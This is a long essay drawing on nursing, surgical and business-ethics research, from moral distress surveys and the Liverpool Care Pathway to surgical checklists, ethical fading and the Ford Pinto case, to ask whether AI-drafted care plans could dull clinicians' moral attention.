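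Zhao and colleagues found that sensitivity scores differed by department in one analysis but not in another. Emergency nurses had the lowest average, 3.26, based on only two studies with 345 nurses in total. (The paper's discussion mistakenly attributes this figure to intensive-care nurses, whose average was 4.18.) Zhao and colleagues explain low scores in emergency departments by burnout and moral distress, which they think weaken sensitivity. Elsewhere they say that greater sensitivity relieves distress, because nurses who recognise a problem can deal with it. Jameton's definition suggests a third possibility, that a nurse who notices more has more to be distressed about. Which of these happens may depend on whether the nurse is free to act.

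*Moral courage and its influencing factor among oncology specialist nurses* found a similar pattern among 349 nurses. Those with more moral courage scored higher on sensitivity (a correlation of 0.547) and slightly lower on distress (−0.223). Courageous nurses may suffer less because they act on what they notice. Or a well-run ward may make courage easier and give nurses less to be distressed about.

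The sensitivity scale in that study also partly measures how heavily moral matters weigh on the nurse, because four of its nine items are about a "sense of moral burden". Any correlation between sensitivity and distress would then arise partly because the two measures cover similar feelings. A nurse who had gone numb would score lower because she felt less burdened, even if she noticed as much as ever.

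Surveys taken at one moment cannot show whether distress or reduced moral sensitivity comes first. If distressed nurses scored low on sensitivity, distress might have reduced it, but a staff shortage could also have caused both. These surveys also miss nurses who have already resigned, and on the crescendo model, those nurses will include many who suffered most.

### How the shocking becomes routine

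Nurses might also stop noticing without ever having been distressed. *Beyond Caring* (Chambliss, 1996), based on more than ten years of field research in hospitals, describes how nurses turn events that would overwhelm an outsider into routine. Patients, many of them weak and helpless, too often become objects for the hospital's bureaucracy to process. Ethical decisions that once troubled individuals become struggles for control between occupational groups.

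Routine of this kind doesn't require anyone to overrule the nurse. A student may be appalled the first time she sees a confused old man struggling against a restraint. After a year of seeing it most days, she may walk past, without ever having fought about it and lost. On the crescendo model, she would first have felt strongly for a time that it was wrong. Some of this hardening is necessary, since a nurse who was shocked by every death could not do the job. An observer may find it difficult to tell composure from indifference, but can at least see things on a ward that nobody there would think to mention in a questionnaire.

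Interviews from the 1990s suggest that noticing depends on colleagues too. *Economism, Efficiency, and the Moral Ecology of Good Nursing Practice* (Weiss, Malone and colleagues, 2009) describes interviews with 75 American nurses in 1996 and 1997, when hospitals were cutting costs. One nurse said she had lowered her own standards. She said nurses used to question a wrong dose, or point out that nobody had checked a diabetic patient's blood sugar. Now a nurse might not change a dressing because the doctors hadn't ordered it, and there were "oversights, many oversights".

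Weiss and colleagues link such lapses to the loss of stable teams. Temporary staff did not know one another's habits and had little time to check one another's work. These oversights were clinical, and the nurse who described them had noticed them. But a ward could miss more moral problems in the same way, even if none of its nurses had become less perceptive.

### What nursing scholars expect from AI

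The nursing scholars who wrote about AI in 2026 had similar worries and, like Alves and Alves the year before, relied on argument. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, adopt a definition of moral agency as awareness of an ethical issue, then a choice, then an action. They ask what happens when an AI tool listens to a consultation and determines which of the patient's or a relative's words were noteworthy. If the summary leaves out a hesitation, a nurse who knows the patient only from the record has no chance to notice it. They also warn that people who rely too heavily on the values built into AI systems may lose some of their moral agency. They want nurses to be on the teams that design these systems and AI-written summaries to be clearly labeled.

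*Cared for But Not Cared About?* (Kimani, 2026) is about what patients tell machines. Kimani uses "engineered care" for systems that make people feel cared for without taking responsibility for them. In her example, an anxious student turns to a university's chatbot at midnight, feels heard and manages to sleep. Kimani accepts that the comfort is real. But nobody has assessed how serious the student's distress is, and an institution that measures care by how reassured people feel may conclude that it has met the need. Nurses then have to deal with any distress that returns. Kimani offers no new data on how often this happens.

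Both papers describe ways that less information might reach nurses, even though their own ability to notice could be unharmed. In *Deskilling dilemma*, the medical educators El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) make the stronger claim that over-reliance on technology reduces clinicians' ethical sensitivity itself. They expect such clinicians to be less prepared to recognise when an AI suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests. They are particularly concerned about trainees, but acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on AI deskilling in healthcare, including when it happens and to whom.

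### When distress falls on a ward with AI

Suppose a hospital measures its nurses' distress before AI starts drafting discharge plans and again a year later, and the average has dropped by a third. The drop could be good news. In the Toronto study, common sources of distress included scarce beds and equipment, more patients than staff could safely look after, and excessive paperwork. If the software takes over the paperwork, a nurse may have time to sit down with the 84-year-old who is afraid of her nephew, find out why, and arrange another week on the ward. The nurse would then feel less distress because she was able to help.

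Average moral distress would fall just as far if the nurse read a tidy plan, did not connect it with the patient's silences and went home untroubled. She might also see the patient's fear but consider the plan the software's responsibility. Nikolic does not discuss AI, but if moral residue depends on feeling responsible, a nurse who no longer felt responsible for the plan would suffer less even though she had noticed the fear.

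To find out which had happened, the hospital would need to know more than how distressed its nurses feel. A reviewer could talk to patients and compare what they say with 200 draft plans from each period. Suppose the drafts from before the AI contained 20 moral problems and nurses raised 14. If the AI's drafts contain 8 and nurses raise 6, the fall in distress probably reflects better plans. If they still contain 20 and nurses raise only 7, better plans don't explain the fall, and the reviewer would have to ask the nurses about particular patients to learn whether they missed the other 13 problems or kept quiet about them. The hospital should also include nurses who left during the year, in case distress fell because the most troubled ones were gone.

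The timing of the change would also help distinguish the causes. A nurse who can see that the AI's plans are wrong, but lacks the authority or time to change them, is in the position Jameton described, with the software as one more constraint. On the crescendo model, her distress would rise for months before any numbness set in. If she were instead losing the skill through lack of practice, or getting used to the plans, her distress would be more likely to fall from the start.

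Two surveys a year apart could miss that rise. Hamric describes Wocial's "moral distress thermometer", on which staff rate their distress over the past week, and a ward could use it every month. The answer would affect what the hospital should do. A nurse who had gone numb after months of being right but unable to change the plan would need the power to change it, and extra practice at writing plans by hand would not help her.

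## What happened when checklists took over decisions about care?

Hospitals handed decisions about care to written procedures long before software was an option. A task list determines what a nurse does next, and a care pathway determines much of the care a dying patient receives. If giving up decisions weakens moral attention, it should have done so in staff who worked from lists. Researchers rarely measured what these staff noticed, but they recorded which decisions staff gave up and, in some cases, what happened to the patients.

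### Task lists for student nurses

In *Nurses Under Stress* (1961), the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies Lyth describes a British teaching hospital whose matron had asked for help allocating student nurses to practical work. The students were anxious, often off sick with minor illnesses, and leaving in large numbers. Menzies Lyth concluded that the hospital had, without anyone planning it, organised the work to shield nurses from the distress of caring for suffering and dying patients.

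A typical ward had about thirty patients, eight to ten students and two qualified nurses. Each student did a few tasks for many patients instead of looking after a few patients herself. She had to do the tasks in a set order, at set times and in a set way. Even if the ward suddenly became busy, she could not rearrange her list or skip something less important. Nurses checked and counter-checked one another's decisions, including many that were neither important nor dangerous. They called a student "responsible" if she carried out her tasks faithfully, although Menzies Lyth points out that the word ordinarily describes someone who uses discretion wisely.

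Menzies Lyth thought this arrangement protected students at the time and harmed them later. Because they seldom made decisions, they had few chances to live with the results and gain confidence. When they eventually faced decisions that no list covered, they were poorly prepared. Vallor applied this argument from lack of practice to technology half a century later. But the hospital had removed decisions because making them was stressful, while employers usually adopt AI to save time or money.

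She relied on observation and conversation. Few of the nurses struck her as confident that they could decide well, but she didn't test how well they decided or compare the hospital with one that gave students more freedom. Her account is mostly about deciding, and some of the students were clearly noticing a good deal. Those who followed instructions carefully could feel that they were violating the principles of good nursing, or common sense. She believed that the better students suffered most and that a significant number of them gave up training. If so, the hospital was losing attentive people because they quit, much as Nikolic suspects hospitals do today.

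The hospital's division of work may have been a greater threat to noticing. Students tended to refer to patients by bed number or illness, although senior nurses taught them not to. A student who takes thirty temperatures spends a minute or two with each patient. She may not learn that the man in bed nine has stopped eating since his wife's last visit, because a different student collects the trays. Even if every student were perceptive, they could all miss his distress.

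### The Liverpool Care Pathway

In the 1990s, staff at a hospital and a hospice in Liverpool devised a care plan for people expected to die within hours or days. They wanted to bring hospice standards to hospital wards, where palliative care specialists could not see every dying patient. *The Liverpool Care Pathway for the Dying Patient* (Seymour and Clark, 2018) traces how the plan spread. A single document replaced the usual medical and nursing notes, with prompts about comfort, drugs to prescribe in advance, treatments to stop, and the psychological and spiritual needs of the patient and family. In earlier versions, a team could agree that a patient was dying if the patient had at least two of four signs: being bedridden, being semi-comatose, being able to take only sips of fluid, or no longer being able to take tablets.

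The pathway's designers intended staff to depart from it when a patient needed something different and to write down why, a procedure known as variance recording. By 2008 the government was strongly recommending the pathway wherever patients were likely to die.

After complaints from bereaved families and a hostile press campaign, ministers asked Baroness Julia Neuberger to chair an independent review of the Liverpool Care Pathway. Her panel received 483 submissions from members of the public and 91 from health and care professionals, and met another 113 people in person. *More Care, Less Pathway*, its 2013 report, concluded that patients died peaceful and dignified deaths when well-trained and well-resourced teams used the pathway. It also found that staff sometimes treated the pathway as a "tick box exercise" where care was already poor.

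Many doctors and nurses read the document as a set of instructions, so they stopped making decisions its designers had meant to leave to them. Hospital staff appeared to start some patients on a morphine pump as the "next step", even if morphine was the wrong drug or the patient didn't need pain relief. A consultant told the panel about a surgical professor who tended to end discussions of certain patients by saying "this patient is unfit for surgery, so LCP".

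Relatives complained most about food and water. Some said that staff had kept drinks from dying patients, although the pathway did not require this. The panel saw no clinical justification for refusing a drink to someone who wanted one, unless drinking would cause distress. These accounts are among the most troubling in the review because anyone can see that a person is thirsty without training in palliative care. But a nurse who withheld water because she thought the form forbade it may have noticed the thirst, in which case her mistake was to trust the form over the patient.

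The panel could not say how common any of this was, because it heard from people who had chosen to come forward. By then, newspapers had been attacking the pathway for years, and the coverage may have affected how some relatives understood what they had seen. Interviews from 2009 avoid this second problem because they took place before most of the coverage. *‘It doesn't do the care for you’* (Sleeman, Koffman and colleagues, 2015) reports what 25 staff at a South London teaching hospital thought of such pathways. A senior intensive care doctor worried about "people switching off their brains". Another interviewee said that the pathway seemed to absolve staff from making clinical decisions. A senior physician described doctors who had "switched off" and handed the patient over once the patient was on the pathway.

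Junior staff often liked the pathway because it told them what to do, and some of their seniors distrusted it for the same reason. Nurses found it especially helpful at weekends, when they might otherwise not know what the doctors intended. One senior doctor thought a form could save a ten-minute conversation when a new person took over. But a colleague might have used that conversation to mention that the patient was frightened. None of the 25 said that pathways gave patients better deaths. Many of them, however, worked in intensive care, where the hospital did not routinely use the Liverpool pathway, so some were probably describing what they feared rather than what they saw each day.

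Defenders of the pathway replied that people were blaming a tool for bad care. Wrigley (2015), in *Ethics and end of life care*, argues that the panel had found failures to use the pathway properly. In his view, these called for better training, communication and ethical decision-making, but did not justify abolishing an approach that many people regarded as best practice.

Much of the panel's own evidence supports him. Hospices had more staff per patient, and their staff generally used the document as a set of reminders. About one patient in ten seemed to be dying and then rallied, and hospice staff were used to taking people off the pathway. In some hospitals, training was an hour-long lecture that doctors could miss, and the most junior doctor might have to fill in the form at three in the morning. The designers had recommended continuing education and expert facilitators on site, but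 Seymour and Clark report that the number of facilitators fell over time and people came to think the document could work by itself.

An Italian trial, published after the panel reported, supports the defenders somewhat. Researchers randomly assigned 16 hospital wards to use the pathway or carry on as usual, and studied the care of 308 patients who died of cancer. Staff on the pathway wards also received training, according to the systematic review *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes*. Families' overall ratings of care did not differ significantly between the two groups. Two of the nine secondary outcomes, control of breathlessness and respect, were better on the pathway wards. One or two of nine outcomes may improve by chance, but there was no sign that having a form to complete made trained staff treat patients with less respect.

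One weakness in this defence is that the pathway was meant for staff who were not experts in palliative care. If it worked well only for people who already knew what good care looked like, it failed the staff who most needed it, and they might have taken a completed form as proof that they had missed nothing. But removing the form would not teach them what good care looked like either. The panel acknowledged that care had been uneven, with many poor examples, before hospitals widely adopted the pathway. It still recommended replacing the pathway with an individual plan for each patient. Hospitals were supposed to stop using the pathway by July 2014, but in late 2015 MPs heard that some places were still using thinly disguised versions.

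### Hourly rounds

Staff at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, had left patients unfed or lying in soiled sheets. After the scandal, the prime minister, David Cameron, announced in January 2012 that nurses should check on every patient hourly. This practice, called intentional rounding, came from the United States. The nurse opens with a set phrase and then goes through the "4 Ps": whether the patient is comfortably positioned, has personal needs such as going to the toilet, is in pain, and can reach their belongings. The nurse then asks whether the patient needs anything else, says when the next visit will be and signs a chart. In principle, the nurse no longer has to decide whom to visit, when to go or what to ask.

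To evaluate rounding, researchers first surveyed hospital trusts, the organisations that run English public hospitals. Of the 108 that replied, 105 had introduced rounding. They then studied six wards in three trusts. Sims, Leamy and colleagues (2020), in *The delivery of compassionate nursing care in a tick-box culture*, report interviews there with 33 nursing staff, 17 senior nurses and managers, 34 patients and 28 family carers. The researchers also watched 240 rounds, according to a summary by the NIHR, the public research body that funded the work.

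Several nursing staff said that rounding had made contact with patients more frequent, but only three of them, and none of the managers, thought it had made the contact better. A healthcare assistant called rounding a task "that you're trying to do, you know, and get through". Even the increase in frequency is uncertain, because it is based on staff impressions. The researchers' observations suggested that most contact took place outside the rounds, and that nurses already saw patients more often than the schedule required.

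Most patients and carers did not know the rounds existed. They valued nurses who were friendly, had a sense of humour and responded when called, and some disliked the idea of a script. One patient wanted nurses to use "initiative and sensitivity, gut feeling, whatever you like to call it".

Nurses valued the chart mainly as proof that they had done their work, in case of a complaint. Some said that colleagues signed for checks nobody had made. One described a colleague who kept doing her paperwork while a patient's buzzer sounded. That colleague presumably heard it, so the paperwork had affected her priorities rather than what she noticed.

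Sims and colleagues found little evidence that rounding made care more compassionate. Their conclusion that it does not improve compassionate care goes further than their interviews can support, because they had no comparison wards without rounds and nursing managers had chosen the wards. There is also little evidence that rounding harmed anyone's judgment. The NIHR summary mentions a concern that such a prescriptive approach could deskill nurses, but nobody tested their skills, and most said they worked exactly as they had before. If nurses fill in a chart after using their own judgment, the chart takes up their time but doesn't replace that judgment.

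A director of nursing worried about how rounding might affect nurses' ambitions. The director regarded the hourly check as a minimum and wanted nurses who could say what would make a difference to "Mr Smith" because they had "spotted" it. Even a minimum would be worth having on a ward like those at Mid Staffordshire, because a patient whose water is out of reach is better off with a nurse who moves it because a chart requires it than with one who never comes.

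### A checklist in the operating theatre

The best evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Teams went through it aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the room. Many items had a definite answer, such as the patient's identity or the number of sponges. Others required thought, as when the surgeon described any critical or unexpected steps and the anaesthetist raised concerns specific to that patient. Everyone also gave their name and role.

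The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist came in and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The share of patients for whom staff carried out all six of the safety steps being tracked rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent.

Those six steps cannot be the whole explanation. One hospital was already completing all six for 94 per cent of its patients and didn't improve on that rate with the checklist, yet its complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. Pausing to talk may have helped staff notice problems that weren't on the checklist. But the study had no control group, so something else at that hospital may have changed, or staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them.

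The results in Ontario were much less impressive. The province began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted one. The risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with the checklist reducing the odds of death by as much as a fifth, or with no benefit, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had seen.

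One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without the conversation it was meant to prompt. The province did not require formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals ran some educational programme. Almost every large community hospital later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted those figures (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist). Even if they were accurate, they would show only that someone had completed the form. Another possible explanation is that Haynes and colleagues overestimated the benefit. The Ontario data cannot settle the matter because they do not record what the teams said to one another.

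These studies counted deaths and complications, and neither tested whether anyone noticed a moral problem. They are useful here because they show that a list may sometimes help skilled people catch what they would otherwise miss.

### When does a list direct attention?

Suppose the hospital in the discharge example adds a checklist. The nurse can truthfully tick "Destination confirmed", because the 84-year-old is going to her nephew's house. If the item is instead "What worries the patient about going home?", the nurse has to find out or make something up. An open question seems more likely to reveal the patient's fear.

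However, a checklist's wording isn't enough to make staff consider each patient's needs. The hourly round ended with an open question, and the Liverpool document had space for staff to explain why a patient needed something different. Staff could ask the question on their way to the next bed or leave the space blank. In an operating theatre, colleagues can hear if the anaesthetist says nothing when supposed to raise concerns, but nobody is there to notice what a nurse leaves out when filling in a chart alone at the end of a shift.

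How well a checklist works also depends on what its user already knows. The prompt "Concerns specific to the patient" helps an anaesthetist who has seen hundreds of patients and can tell which ones worry her, but it would do little for a student in her first week. This may be why hospice staff could use the Liverpool pathway as a reminder while junior doctors in hospitals followed it as an instruction. Hospices also had more staff and closer contact with families, so their better results may have had little to do with how they used the form.

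Lists work best for problems that people can name in advance. A missing sponge is the same sort of problem in every operation, but someone drawing up a discharge form is unlikely to think of asking whether a patient is frightened of a nephew. Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* quotes the view that checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in real use. A list that short has to leave out most of what could trouble a particular patient. The Liverpool pathway's designers tried to cover physical, psychological, social and spiritual needs, and the panel called the resulting document complicated. After nearly ten years of use, nobody had tested it independently and prospectively.

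Checklists could weaken moral attention if staff treat a finished list as a sign that all is well. They would then catch more of the problems on the list and fewer of the others. None of these studies counted problems that weren't on the list. Researchers could do so by giving two groups of nurses the same discharge plans and only one group a checklist. They would plant some problems that the list covers and some that it doesn't, and leave some plans without problems to count false alarms.

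No one tested staff after taking a list away, so it is unclear whether any effect lasts. Menzies Lyth expected a lasting effect because her students were missing experience they would need later. The doctors who "switched off" when a patient went on the pathway may have been fully attentive to their next patient, in which case the effect would be momentary. Chambliss found that a hospital ward can also dull people's reactions without any list, so a nurse who walks past a distressed patient after years of form-filling may have stopped reacting for other reasons.

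### Where the comparison with AI fails

A printed checklist is the same for every patient, while an AI system can draft a plan from one patient's notes. If a night nurse had recorded that the 84-year-old twice asked to stay another week, the AI's discharge plan might include her request and a suggestion that someone talk to her about her nephew, neither of which would fit in a tick box for "destination". A common complaint about the Liverpool pathway was that staff used one plan for everybody, and that complaint does not apply to a system that produces a different plan for each person.

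Staff can learn the limits of a fixed list. A nurse who has used the same form for a year knows that it has no question about family, and she can make a habit of asking. An AI's omissions may differ from one patient to the next, so she cannot learn them in the same way. Gaps in a form are also easier to see. The Neuberger panel saw pathway documents in which staff had left the sections about relatives blank, a warning that nobody may have spoken to the family. An AI asked to complete the same section could write a plausible sentence from whatever was in the notes.

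Variance recording would also have to change, because it relies on nurses giving a reason when they depart from a standard plan. If the AI has already tailored the plan to the patient, a nurse who accepts it has nothing to explain. The hospital could record the changes nurses make to the AI's drafts, but few changes might mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them closely.

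The checklist that worked best in these studies left much of the thinking to the team. An AI draft usually supplies the answer along with the question, so research on checklists is a poor guide to how attentively people approve AI drafts. This research is more relevant to an AI that reads the notes and asks the nurse why this patient keeps wanting to stay, because she would still have to find out. But unlike a surgical team's checklist, the AI would choose which question to ask, and a nurse who came to rely on its questions might stop thinking of her own.

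How the institutions behaved may be a better guide to what will happen with AI. English hospitals adopted the Liverpool pathway faster than they trained people to use it, and nurses on hourly rounds valued the chart because it protected them. Ontario required its hospitals to report compliance, and the reported rates were soon close to 100 per cent. A hospital that requires a nurse's signature on every AI-drafted discharge plan will probably get the signatures, whether or not the nurses read the plans closely.

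## How does the ethical side of a decision drop out of view?

A nurse who signs a discharge plan without reading it misses its faults, but people can also look closely at a decision, know the main facts and still not treat it as an ethical one. Business researchers have studied this second process, which Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) named in *Ethical Fading*. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, argues that ethical failures in complex organisations rarely begin with one deliberate wrong and more often come from moral considerations gradually dropping out of routine decisions.

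### Four aids to self-deception

Soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick wrote that executives often fail to see the ethical side of a decision at all, because they deceive themselves. Someone who wants a bonus and also wants to think well of herself can have both, as long as the decision seems to be purely about business. Tenbrunsel and Messick therefore did not think that more ethics training would have prevented the scandals, since such training is based on the assumption that executives see a choice between ethics and profit and choose badly.

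In Tenbrunsel and Messick's account, something in a person's surroundings prompts the self-deception. She then becomes less likely to see the decision as an ethical matter and more likely to see it as a business, legal or personal one, and she acts accordingly. They describe four "enablers" that make this easier.

One way is through euphemism. Accountants call a method "aggressive" when it may be illegal, armies call dead civilians "collateral damage", and companies that lay people off say they are "right-sizing", which draws attention to the savings and away from the people who lost their jobs. Experiments confirm that wording affects behaviour. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes one in which two people divided a sum of money. They were more generous when the instructions referred to claiming a share than when they referred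 to accepting or rejecting an offer, although the game was the same. The result does not show, however, that anyone had lost sight of an ethical issue.

Another enabler is the slippery slope. People become numb to things they see repeatedly, and they may not notice a decline if each step is small enough to look like the one before. In four laboratory studies by Gino and Bazerman (2009), participants had the job of catching cheating. They were less likely to criticise someone whose behaviour worsened gradually than someone whose behaviour worsened all at once, partly because they didn't notice the gradual change. These participants knew they were looking for cheating, so someone who isn't looking for it might miss even more.

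People also make mistakes about what causes harm. Tenbrunsel and Messick say that people tend to look for a guilty person and overlook a faulty system, favour explanations that blame somebody else, and judge harm they allow less severely than harm they cause. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes an experiment in which how people felt about themselves affected whether they believed a voice they heard was their own. People can probably disown a decision in a similar way, especially one that five colleagues also signed.

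The last enabler is that people are limited to their own viewpoint. Even when they try to imagine someone else's position, they do so from their own, so they cannot accurately judge how their actions affect others. Because this limit applies to everyone all the time, it is hard to see how it could explain why ethics fades from one decision and not another.

Self-deception is also puzzling, because people seem to need some knowledge of a thing to hide it from themselves. Tenbrunsel and Messick acknowledge the puzzle and leave open whether the process is conscious. Rees and colleagues quote a trader who knew that the steady returns of Bernard Madoff's fund, later exposed as a fraud, were statistically impossible. Everyone was curious, the trader recalled, but "You'd stop yourself from wondering." The trader stopped thinking about a problem after noticing it, whereas a nurse who never connects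 a patient's silences with the discharge plan doesn't notice the problem in the first place.

### Blindness without a motive

Palazzo and colleagues explain ethical blindness more by context than by self-deception. They start from frames, the mental structures people use to simplify complicated situations. A manager may see a factory closure as the end of an inefficient business, while people in the town see families losing their homes. Palazzo and colleagues compare this to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Nobody can see both at once, but most people can switch between them. Ethical blindness becomes likely when someone can no longer switch, which they call "rigid framing".

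In Palazzo and colleagues' model, pressure from the immediate situation, the organisation and the wider society can all make the way people frame a decision more rigid. At first, people often sense a conflict between what they are doing and what they believe. Under steady pressure they consider less and less, and the conflict fades until they no longer feel it. Palazzo and colleagues add that people can be too rigid about an ethical frame as well as an economic one.

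The two accounts lead to different expectations when a person has little to gain. If fading depends on self-deception, it should be strongest when someone benefits from not seeing the ethical issue. If it depends on framing, it could happen to a nurse who gains only a few minutes by approving a plan. The remedies differ too. A hospital worried about rigid framing might have a social worker read the plans, since they would ask different questions. That would help less with people who had a reason to avoid the answers.

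### The Pinto file

In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (2013), a reprint of a 1992 article, the management professor Dennis Gioia describes losing sight of an ethical issue. As a student he had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and criticised the conduct of big companies. He joined Ford in 1972, hoping to change it from the inside. By the summer of 1973 he was coordinating its vehicle recalls. About 100 recall campaigns were under way, more than half of them for safety reasons, and he also had to watch incoming reports for new problems.

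A few of those reports concerned the Pinto, a small car that sometimes caught fire after being hit from behind at low speed. Gioia looked for many incidents or a directly traceable cause, and found neither in the Pinto reports. He explains his reaction using the psychological concept of a script, a mental structure that lets someone recognise a familiar situation and respond without thinking it through. He needed a script to do the job, but his did not include ethical considerations.

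It also came to leave little room for feeling. Early on, he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had put a stranger at risk by overlooking something, but that soon stopped. The legal office may have contributed to this by forbidding staff to say "problem" in public and telling them to say "condition" instead.

One report disturbed Gioia because it came with photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, but he filed it without marking it as special. Later he saw a burnt Pinto at a Ford depot and felt such revulsion that he asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues, who had not had the same experience, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall.

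The office then learned about crash tests Ford had run before selling the car. Eight of the eleven cars tested had potentially catastrophic fuel tank ruptures, and Ford had modified the other three to protect the tank. Gioia's group compared the Pinto with other small cars, decided that it was "merely the worst of a bad lot", and again voted against a recall. He left Ford in 1975. Three years later the federal safety regulator declared the Pinto defective, and Ford recalled the 1971 to 1976 models.

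The best-known part of the story is a Ford memo comparing the $137 million cost of a production fix with $49.5 million in benefits, with each prevented death valued at $200,000. By Gioia's account, his office instead decided by asking whether the case matched the pattern of earlier recalls.

It is debatable whether Gioia failed to notice the ethical issue. He calls the first vote a good business decision "even if people might be dying", so he had the morally important information. But he remembers "no strong ethical overtones". In signal detection terms, the script worked partly like a strict threshold, because a case that made him uneasy still had to meet the usual criteria before he would press it. The muting of his emotions may have had a different effect, making him less able to tell the worst reports from the others if they no longer made him much more uneasy.

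He wrote this nearly twenty years later, and he concedes that his explanation may look self-serving. He also lists less flattering ones, such as that he gave in to keep a good job. He owned a Pinto throughout and sold it to his sister, so it is unlikely that he was knowingly concealing a serious danger. But a man who had considered the risk and judged it acceptable would probably have done the same.

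His later change of mind is hard to reconcile with the idea that ethical blindness is temporary. For several years after he began teaching the case to business students, some of whom were angry with him, he was still convinced that he had voted correctly. He later concluded that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. Either he kept seeing the case the same way for years after leaving the job, or he had seen it well enough at the time and later judged it differently.

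### A small fine

A memoir cannot show what causes fading. Five years before publishing their theory, the same two psychologists reported experiments on one possible cause in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (1999). Each participant played the manager of a factory that gave off a toxic gas. To satisfy environmentalists and avoid new legislation, the industry had agreed to run its scrubbers, which clean the gas, 80 per cent of the time. Running them was expensive, and each manager had to decide whether to keep to the agreement.

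The researchers varied what would happen to a manager who didn't:

| | Chance of getting caught | Fine | Average cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | No inspections | None | $0 |
| Weak sanction | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Strong sanction | More than 50% | $2 million | More than $1 million |

The last column shows the chance multiplied by the fine. The weak sanction gave someone who cared only about money a slight reason to comply. Yet in two studies, participants cooperated less under a weak sanction than under none.

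The second study suggested why. *Blind Spots III* (Wechsler, 2011) quotes a summary from a book by Tenbrunsel and the management scholar Max Bazerman. Most participants saw an ethical decision when there were no inspections or fines, but when there were, most saw a business decision and seemed to be weighing the chance of getting caught against the cost. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's model, a sanction changes what kind of decision people think they are making, and its size starts to matter once they think of the decision as business. So a fine averaging $2,500 is large enough to make people think of the decision as business but too small to deter them.

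Two other possible explanations don't require a manager to lose sight of the ethical issue. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* argues that sanctions undermine people's trust that others will cooperate. A manager who hears about inspections may suspect that other factories are cheating and conclude that legislation is coming whatever she does. Wechsler also reports the book's suggestion that people resist attempts to restrict their freedom.

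The measure of fading is also indirect. The researchers told every participant that the gas worried environmentalists, so nobody had to notice the problem on their own. Someone who calls the choice a business decision may still know that the gas is harmful, and someone who has chosen to cheat has a reason to prefer that label.

Evidence from real factories supports the finding about behaviour. *Certainty of Punishment* examined wastewater from American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001 and found that making punishment more certain or more severe could backfire where enforcement was weak. The data cover discharges, so they cannot show how managers thought about them. Sanctions do not always do harm, however. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, conclude that incentives are sometimes counterproductive, for instance when they weaken people's ethical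 motives. People can learn from a fine that something is wrong as well as what it costs, and Chui and Grieder (2019) point out that a good system of sanctions ought to be a source of moral influence itself.

### How reliable is this research?

Researchers have often inferred ethical fading from behaviour without observing it. Rees and colleagues argue that fading might explain the results of older negotiation experiments. In one, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. The usual explanation is that a bigger prize makes lying more worthwhile. Rees and colleagues suggest that it may also focus people on themselves until the ethical side fades. Both explanations fit the result, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

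In another, more informative experiment they discuss, negotiators who faced a loss were more likely to lie than those who faced a gain, but only under time pressure. If they had been calculating coolly, extra time should not have removed the difference. This suggests their dishonesty was partly automatic, although people can act automatically and still know they are lying.

Behavioural ethics, the field that produced much of this work, has also had serious problems with its data. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom, supposedly because signing first brought ethics to mind. In 2020 the five of them and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada showed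 that someone had fabricated the data in the paper's field experiment with a car insurer.

In 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in four papers co-written by Gino, including the signing paper. Journals retracted all four. The other three matter less here because they concerned dishonesty and creativity, feelings of inauthenticity, and the moral discomfort of networking. Gino has denied falsifying data. The slippery-slope studies were not among the four papers, but they share two authors with the signing paper. A replication by an independent team would make them much more convincing.

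A well-known study of moral reminders has also failed to replicate. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. A coordinated replication by many laboratories, published by Bruno Verschuere and colleagues in 2018, found no such reduction.

Both failures involved reminders meant to bring ethics back into view, and neither study tested whether people lose sight of it in the first place. They are still some evidence against the theory. If people cheat because they have lost sight of the ethical side, a reminder at the right moment should help. These reminders may have been too weak, or many of the people who cheated may have been aware of the ethical side all along.

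### Nudges and ethical competence

As Palazzo and colleagues describe it, the result of ethical fading should pass when the situation changes. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot*, the business academics Friedland, Balkin and Myrseth worry that digital nudges could have a more lasting effect. These nudges are the prompts, targets and small rewards that companies build into software to steer what employees do. The academics argue that nudging may gradually reduce people's "willingness and capacity" to reflect on the ethical side of their decisions, and that AI assistants could make this worse because companies can customise them to steer staff more precisely.

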